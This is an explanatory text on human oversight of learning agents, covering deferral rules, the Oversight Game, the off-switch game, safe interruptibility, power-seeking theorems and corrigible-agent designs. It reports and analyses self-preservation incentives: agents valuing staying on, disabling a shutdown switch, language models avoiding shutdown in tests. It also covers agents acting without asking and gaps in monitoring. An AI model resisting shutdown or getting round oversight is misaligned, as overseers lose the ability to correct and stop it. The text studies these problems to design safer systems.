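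In the invented example, the machine's mistakes in three harmless-looking states lead to a harmful one. The sequential method deferred in those three states, while a version that considered only immediate rewards deferred in the harmful state, when it was too late. The researchers built the example to have this problem, so the result mainly confirms that the method works as intended. In the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a dose appear quickly, looking ahead made almost no difference.

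The HIV studies used records of 32,960 patients, and the "expert" was a recommended drug therapy. In the first study, the margins of error for the expert and sequential deferral overlap. No patient received treatment under these deferral rules, so the values have the usual weaknesses of estimates from past data.

Joshi and colleagues also give the expert a reason for each deferral by separating uncertainty about the outcome that comes from having too little data from uncertainty that comes from chance in the environment. In one case from the invented example, having too little data accounted for less than 1% of the total variance, so more records would hardly have helped, and the expert's choice of action mattered more.

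### Handing over control and taking it back

Each handover itself takes effort. Suppose a person controls the pump for four weeks out of eight, and each change of control carries a penalty of 3. If she and the agent alternate weekly, starting with the agent, the seven changes add up to a penalty of 21, compared with 3 for the single change needed if she takes the last four weeks together.

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) includes this cost in an MDP whose action is the choice of who acts next. The state consists of the current situation and who was last in control. The total cost of each step is the cost of what happens in the environment, plus a cost for whoever is in control and a cost for switching.

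The model has two layers. In the first, the program chooses a driver, who then chooses an action according to their own habits. In the second, the environment responds to the action. Separating the layers lets the program estimate the driver's habits independently of how the environment responds, and reuse what it has learned about the environment with a new driver.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated three-lane road. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine had trained on empty roads, and the simulated human misjudged the penalty for each lane by a random amount. The program learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to switch to the human as traffic grew. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with one human driver, and much better with ten different drivers and shared knowledge of the road.

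The program's average extra cost per step, compared with the best switching policy, shrinks towards zero in the long run. To achieve this, the program has to try both drivers in situations where it's not yet clear which is better. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it would sometimes put the worse driver in control of a car.

The machine's policy in that experiment was fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the policy and the switching rule together, so that the machine can specialise in what the human does badly. Their program first learns from records of the human driving alone, then continues to learn while the two share control, because people may drive differently when control keeps switching between them and the machine.

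They tried three scenarios on a similar simulated road:

- The human doesn't notice cars and the machine doesn't notice grass. Together they did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time.
- The human wants to keep control, so every step of machine control costs 1. The human still doesn't notice cars, but the machine sees everything. The machine drove about 25% of the time, mostly to avoid danger.
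- The human overlooks cars for one step after taking over, and the machine can't see stones. A machine that stopped learning after the first stage handed over to avoid a stone, and the human then hit a car. The machine that kept learning stayed in control in that situation and avoided both.

The third scenario matters most for a designer, because records of a person working alone can't show how she performs just after a handover. The agent needs to ask early enough for her to understand the situation. But both papers simulate every human with a short program, so a designer can't learn from the experiments how long a real driver needs.

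### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's accuracy can also change during a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found that nine of the people labelling simple photographs each lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session, even though they passed the attention checks.

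The method's deferral rule uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. If the pump inspector's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, such a rule could respond to her mistakes by no longer calling her after a first alarm.

Mou and colleagues report higher accuracy than standard deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. All the experts were simulated, although in the photograph task their changes in accuracy followed those of real people. The method also needs somebody to check the expert's answers, which may take months in medicine. Once the program stops deferring to an expert, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered, so it can only rely on patterns from training, such as improvement after a break.

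The program's own questions may cause her fatigue. The designer can add the number of recent questions to the state, as with the manager's skill.

### The Oversight Game

In all these methods, the program decides when the person takes over, and the person always responds. But a busy supervisor may approve a request without looking at it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) therefore models the agent and the person as two players who each choose an action at every step.

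A fixed, trained policy proposes an action. The agent chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. The model deliberately prevents her from overriding an agent that plays, to represent systems that are too fast or costly to interrupt.

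The main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by asking less does not harm the person. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ of both players' policies captures what either gains by changing policy alone. Each player's value then splits into Φ and a part that depends only on the other player's policy:

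V_agent = Φ + U_agent(person's policy)

V_person = Φ + U_person(agent's policy)

The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_person does not fall if the agent switches from ask to play in some state. This means being asked can benefit the person only through Φ.

Now let the agent switch from ask to play in one state while the person's policy stays the same, and suppose this does not lower the agent's value. U_agent has not changed, so

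Φ(play) − Φ(ask) = V_agent(play) − V_agent(ask) ≥ 0.

For the person,

V_person(play) − V_person(ask) = [Φ(play) − Φ(ask)] + [U_person(play) − U_person(ask)].

The first bracket is at least zero by the previous line, and the second is at least zero by the ask-burden assumption, so the person's value does not fall either.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that anything that helps the agent helps the person by definition. Overman and Bayati use such a reward in their experiments, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. This reward can be designed without knowing the agent's original reward, but somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state.

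If the two rewards differ by a private amount of up to κ per step for each player, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With the pump's discount factor of 0.9 and κ = 1, this limit is 40, more than half the value of a Good pump.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a bad outcome that neither player can fix alone. Suppose the proposed action is certain to be unsafe. With a penalty of 50 and charges of 0.1, the shared reward for that step is:

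| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50.0 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the person trusts, the agent saves 0.1 by playing, and this does not harm her, as the theorem states, but the unsafe action still goes ahead. Both would do far better if they switched together. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe policy pair with the least possible oversight exists whenever any safe pair does, and that neither player can reduce the oversight cost further by safely changing only its own policy. The proof does not guarantee that learning will find such a pair.

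In the first experiment, the agent learned an efficient route to a goal on a grid of 10 by 12 squares, and the researchers then placed lava across the route in three places. A simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so each correction was a random safe move. Over 5,000 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero. The agent and the person both started by intervening about 50% of the time and finished at 28.2%. The agent could still reach the goal, so a person who knows what is dangerous can be useful without being better at the task. But the agent and the person learned where to intervene partly from unsafe moves in training, which is acceptable only in simulation.

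The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email, payments or smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without specifying an amount or whether to buy or sell. The researchers trained one version of a language model to play the agent and another version of the same model to play the person. They used 114 scenarios for training and the other 30 for testing. In risky states, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated person oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

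The two models clearly learned to coordinate, but this is weak evidence that a real supervisor would prevent harm. The scenarios' rules made every risky step safe whenever the agent asked and the overseer responded, whereas a real supervisor can look at a request and still miss the problem.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Oversight Game, both players know the rewards and the risks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the person knows how much she values each outcome. Tong keeps the mathematics manageable by assuming that actions do not affect the next situation, although both sides can learn from one round to the next.

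In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that the shelf is damaged and will probably collapse, but the operator can't see this from the floor. For her, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She would therefore trust the robot even if it asked, so asking would only add a penalty of 100. The robot grabs without asking, and the shelf collapses.

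Now suppose the robot and the operator agree beforehand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The operator can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the grab. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she values the outcomes this way. If she doesn't, asking gains nothing. On average, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. The agreement is worthwhile as long as the chance that she values the outcomes this way is above 100/840, or about 12%.

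Without such an agreement, the operator would start overseeing only if she believed the chance of damage was above 34%. Tong also partially analyzes repeated rounds, in which the operator can reach a better response by seeing the results or by learning what the robot's requests mean. That response may come a round late, after the shelf has fallen.

This result is theoretical, with no experiment on people, but it implies that an agent that asks before every action gives the operator no reason to think that this action is worse than the last one. A useful request states what the agent has found, such as "the shelf bracket is bent", so that the operator does not have to infer it from being asked.

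### Which decisions need a person

The comparison of an answer's value with its cost works when the agent's beliefs and rewards are roughly right and mistakes are affordable. For some decisions a designer should require a person's approval whatever the calculation shows:

- **Irreversible decisions.** A needless service costs 5, and next week the agent can do better. If the agent scraps the only pump that fits an old pipe, nobody can correct the mistake.
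- **Cases unlike the past data.** The alarm's error rates come from one type of pump. On a new type, a belief of 0.05 may mean very little.
- **Disputed rewards.** If two districts need water and one pump has failed, the choice depends on how to weigh their needs. The inspector can't settle that by measuring anything, so the decision should go to somebody with the authority to make it.
- **Decisions reserved by law.** A high fee for a person's time doesn't entitle the agent to skip a check that the law requires.

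The designer can enforce asking in these cases outside the learned policy, for example with a shield that blocks the action until a person approves it. The second case is the hardest to automate because a program has to detect that a situation is new. A simple check is to count similar situations in the records and ask a person if there are fewer than some minimum.

The law more often requires that a person be able to intervene than that a person approve each decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including safety components used in supplying water, so it could apply to a program that controls a utility's pumps. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.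 The overseer should also remain aware of automation bias.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It makes some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

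An agent that follows the Oversight Game literally would probably not meet Article 14, because the person can't stop it when it plays. A designer in Europe would have to add a way to interrupt the agent at any time.

Where no law specifies when the agent must ask, the designer can extend its autonomy in stages. At first the agent asks before every decision about the pump. If the inspector agrees with 60 decisions in a row, the error rate is probably below 5%, since an agent with a 5% error rate would have such a run less than one time in twenty. The agent could then handle routine services alone and continue to ask about replacements. The 60 decisions are evidence only for pumps and conditions like those the inspector saw, so the agent should return to the first stage for a new type of pump.

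### An agent that doesn't know it is wrong

The main weakness of the rule for asking is that it relies on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the alarm has a broken wire and never sounds. The agent treats each silence as evidence that the pump is not Worn. Its belief that the pump is Worn settles at about 0.06, and it calculates that an answer is worth 1.0, half the inspector's fee, so it never asks. It also never books a service, and the pump runs until it fails.

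If the agent knew the alarm was dead, its belief would be 0.20 after the first week. An answer would be worth 3.3, so the agent would ask. The fault therefore makes a bad decision more likely and removes the agent's reason to check it.

A wrong reward has the same effect. If the replacement cost is recorded as 5, the agent would run the pump in either condition, so it values the inspector's answer at zero. It would ask about the cost only if the designer had made it uncertain about the reward, as in an assistance game.

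An agent that learns when to defer to a person can still miss cases where it should. Joshi and colleagues sample many models to account for a shortage of data, but all the samples share the same description of the state and the same recorded rewards, so sampling doesn't account for errors in either. In the tool-use scenarios, the researchers marked the risky steps in advance and training penalised the models for missing them, but a deployed agent may meet risks that nobody marked.

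Some checks therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's confidence. The manager could have the inspector visit a random 5% of running pumps each week, at an average cost of 0.1 per pump. About 6% of the silent pumps she visits will be Worn if the alarms work, compared with about 29% if the alarms are dead and the pumps run to failure. In ten visits, she would expect to find fewer than one Worn pump if the alarms work and about three if they are dead. The manager could also compare the number of breakdowns with the agent's forecasts, which costs almost nothing but reveals dead alarms only after some pumps have failed.

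These checks are useful only if the manager can act on them. Once she finds the broken wire, she must be able to stop the agent, even though it has not asked for help and its own calculation gives it no reason to ask.

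## Whether an agent has reason to let itself be stopped

An agent may have a reason to prevent its manager from stopping it, depending on how its model treats being stopped.

### What staying on is worth

Add a state called Off to the pump's model. The agent earns nothing there and never leaves, so the Bellman equation is V(Off) = 0 + 0.9 V(Off), which gives V(Off) = 0. Suppose the manager switches the agent off for good at the end of any week with probability 0.1. For the other states, the equation becomes

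V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + 0.9 × (0.9 Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + 0.1 × 0) ].

This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, and reduces the value of a Good pump from 77.1 to 41.6. An action that disabled the switch would therefore be worth 35.5 to the agent, even though the reward includes no term for survival. The pump's agent has no such action, but a language-model agent with access to a command line might have one.

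The designer chose the value of zero for Off, and could instead include in the return whatever the pump earns when the manager runs it herself after stopping the agent. If she runs pumps to failure, being switched off with a Good pump is then worth 40.1 to the agent. The agent still prefers to stay on, but it would prefer to be stopped if she were better at the job.

Adding the Off state also makes the zero point of the reward matter. Subtracting 11 from every reward doesn't change the best policy in the original model. But it makes every reward negative, so an agent that can switch itself off does so immediately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model of this kind and notes that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

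### Three ways to model an interruption

The model above treats the stop as part of the environment. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how this can distort learning even if the stop is temporary. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, which gives the robot a reward of 0. Leaving aside the step it takes to go out, outdoor work yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and avoid the more important job, although the person meant to protect it from the rain.

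Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a change to the agent's action. The person's button temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving", and the environment stays the same.

A third option is to leave interrupted steps out of the training data. *Can AIs learn to avoid human interruption?* (El Mhamdi, 2017) applies this to several agents that learn at the same time, provided that they can detect interruptions. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories can itself introduce bias. The manager in the earlier example listens for a grinding noise that the log doesn't record. If she interrupts the agent to service most of the grinding pumps, and the designer deletes those weeks, Worn pumps in the remaining data fail 18% of the time instead of 50%. Treating her interruptions as changed actions doesn't fix this, because the agent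 still sees Worn pumps run mostly in quiet weeks, so the state has to include the noise.

### Safe interruptibility

In an MDP, the interrupted agent follows the policy

π_θ(a | s) = θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s).

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy the button imposes, I(s) is the probability that state s triggers an interruption, and θ is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, some schedule of θ rising to 1 lets π become optimal for the task without interruptions, in the situations the interrupted agent meets. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

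A policy that is optimal given the interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first state, or earn 1 for moving to a second state and 1 for each step it stays there. In the second state, however, the button forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying in the first state forever is worth 1.8. If the button takes effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that plans for interruptions stays in the first state, where it can't be interrupted.

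Q-learning avoids this problem because its target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), uses the best next action, even if the button forces another. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the next action that the agent actually takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

When the button forces a′, its low value enters Sarsa's estimate for the step before. In the counterexample, the entries for the first state settle as follows, once exploration has died away:

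| | Stay | Move on |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | below 1.75 |

Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning needs the usual convergence conditions, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions. A button that always worked could prevent this, so θ has to start below 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1, is sufficient. With c = 1, the agent ignores about 14% of interruptions at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. These failures would be a serious defect in a button meant to prevent injuries. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to learn what happens without it.

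The proof also assumes that the reward is correct, although a wrong reward is a common reason to press the button, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent Off state. Under these assumptions, the result shows that an agent can be interrupted without learning to avoid interruptions. But the agent still has no reason to protect the button or prepare for a stop. For example, a robot that expects never to be interrupted again may start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished.

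### The off-switch game

An agent could have a positive reason to accept a stop if it could learn something from the stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. A robot with a plan can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Both want what is best for her, as in an assistance game, but only she knows how much the plan is worth.

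Suppose the agent plans to cut off a district's water for a day to replace a pipe. The shutdown is worth 10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a manager who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad.

In general, if U is the value of the plan and the person judges correctly, deferring beats the better of the other two options by

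Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the good the agent would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. The pump inspector's answer had value for the same reason.

The agent has reason to defer only if the person's choice depends on what the plan is worth. If the switch went off at random, deferring would yield only a fraction of the plan's average value, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off would yield. A designer who models the manager as fixed probabilities in the environment therefore removes the agent's reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an ordinary MDP agent can replace an uncertain reward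 with its average. This is valid only if the agent can't learn more about the reward, and here a press of the switch is evidence about it.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting is worth 4. If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

For this to be better than acting, e must be below one third. With the earlier probabilities, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, so an agent does best to switch itself off if its manager is wrong more than 43% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

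For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[dp/dU] − |μ| P(C),

where p is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead and C is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the plan's value. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if she overrode it equally often at random.

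### When the reason to defer disappears

The agent's prior has to give some probability to the plan's true value. If the prior allows only plans worth 5 or 10, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting a perfect manager decide and to lose by letting one who makes mistakes decide, so it acts without deferring. If the plan is really worth −2 on average, the agent loses 2 on average by acting, when deferring could have earned it 6.

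A designer could respond by making the agent very uncertain, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty lowered the agent's value to the person even as it strengthened the agent's reason to defer. The loss was especially large when the agent had many actions to choose from. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between keeping an agent uncertain enough to have reason to defer and certain enough to be efficient.

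An agent that starts out uncertain may also become certain as it learns. If it comes to believe that the plan is good with probability 0.95, it defers only to a manager who is wrong less than 9.5% of the time. At 0.99, the limit is 2%. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident agent makes the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their game, which lets the agent learn about the plan's value only from the person's decision. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

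The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

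| User's system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an agent that completely shares the user's goals, and whose user makes no mistakes, can still have a reason to act without asking her.

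The agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information makes the agent defer less often. In a variant with three system versions, if the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the agent asks her every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the agent to ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3. When the agent asks, she learns which type it has found, much as the operator learned from the warehouse robot's request that the shelf was unsafe.

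The best reply to this objection is to let the agent report what it knows. If the agent in the first example could tell the user which code it has, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that full reporting allows this in general, but letting the agent report only slightly more may make it defer less. They also assume that the agent can ask without penalty and asks only once. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game extends the original off-switch game to repeated decisions.

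### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

These results concern an agent trying to help a particular person. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies do across many rewards.

Suppose an agent can move to any one of four states, Off or one of three working states, and stay there forever. Each state has a different reward, and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states, and Off gets the highest in six of them. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments. With 99 working states, it avoids shutdown in 99% of them.

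The general theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*. An option is a way of moving through the states, described by how often the agent visits each one. The symmetry assumption is that swapping some pairs of states turns every option after *b* into an option after *a*. The proof needs only this assumption and a technical condition on how the agent reaches these states. Whenever a reward function makes *b* strictly better, swapping the rewards of the same states makes *a* strictly better. Each reward function that favours *b* therefore has a partner that favours *a*, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour *a* as favour *b*.

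Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, the symmetry holds for long-run average reward, and most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues use continuity to show that a strict advantage in power, which they define as the average ability to achieve different goals, persists at discount factors close enough to 1.

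"Most" here means a count that weights every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards this way, because they usually try to specify a good one. The pump's reward, for example, comes from maintenance costs. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observed MDPs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many other decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The extension still counts a procedure's possible settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

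### What the theorem implies for trained systems

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that they assume an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the right behaviour in its training states. Those functions can give new states any reward, so swapping the reward of Off with that of a state the agent can keep returning to shows, as before, that most of them favour avoiding shutdown.

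Thorstad objects that training affects behaviour in new situations, because agents learn general features. An agent that has learned to service nine types of Worn pump will probably service a tenth. This is a strong objection to treating all the possibilities as equally likely, but an agent may still generalise incorrectly, as the one that followed the amber light did. A policy trained by reward also need not pursue any reward function, so counting reward functions is at best an indirect guide to what it will do.

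Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a person's request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will take that evidence into account. The off-switch game relies on the same mechanism, which fails if the agent doesn't care about people's preferences or is already certain what they are.

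In some tests, current language models have avoided a shutdown in order to finish a task, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this in most cases. Thorstad argues that such tests provide little evidence about whether a model would resist when continuing would be catastrophic, partly because the task in the most comprehensive study could not cause any significant harm. That is a fair point about catastrophe, but for the designer of an ordinary agent, any resistance to being stopped is a fault worth fixing, even if it could not lead to catastrophe.

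### Designs for accepting shutdown

Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers earning more in ten weeks to earning less in ten weeks, but has no preference between ten weeks and twenty. This differs from indifference, because adding a little reward to the longer option doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent's preferences therefore violate completeness, one of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis.

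Thorstad reports that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The training reward encourages both usefulness and neutrality about how long the agent runs. Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), summed over the possible run lengths l, and is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins collected as a fraction of the most the agent could have collected in a run of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

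Thorstad's main criticism is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press the button and collect 100 in a longer one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each option half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be acceptable where staying on longer adds little, but experiments in grid worlds can't establish how often that is true of real work.

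Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several goals instead. (A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority: waiting for the person, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. If the task term lies between −B and B, one condition on the weights is

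α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Doubling both sides shows that an agent that acts without waiting loses 2α₁, which is more than it could gain from lying, side effects and the task combined. It therefore waits even if it is 99% sure of its plan and the person is wrong 5% of the time, whereas the agent in the off-switch game would act. This removes the problem of the overconfident agent, at least in theory.

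Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. A designer would try to avoid both of these faults, so the result gives reason to distrust a single reward but doesn't prove that one will always fail.

When the five terms are learned approximations, the chance of a violation in one step is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. But the bound uses the largest learning error over every possible course of events, which tests on a sample can't establish. A version for many steps also covers copies the agent makes of itself. If an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps remain possible.

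*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes the shutdown instruction in an assistance game by making it part of every action. It also requires preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another, so they violate the continuity axiom, whereas Thornley's proposal drops completeness.

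An agent that accepts shutdown can still do harm if nobody stops it. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, and guarantees a benefit only if the person switches the agent off whenever her information favours doing so. The one-step version of the agent waits for her before every action, and this is the kind of routine that makes people stop reading requests closely. If she becomes so tired that she is wrong half the time, deferring on the plan with a 20% chance of harm is worth 8 − 12 × 0.5 = 2, while acting alone is worth 4. Nayebi's agent still waits, and she approves half of the harmful plans.
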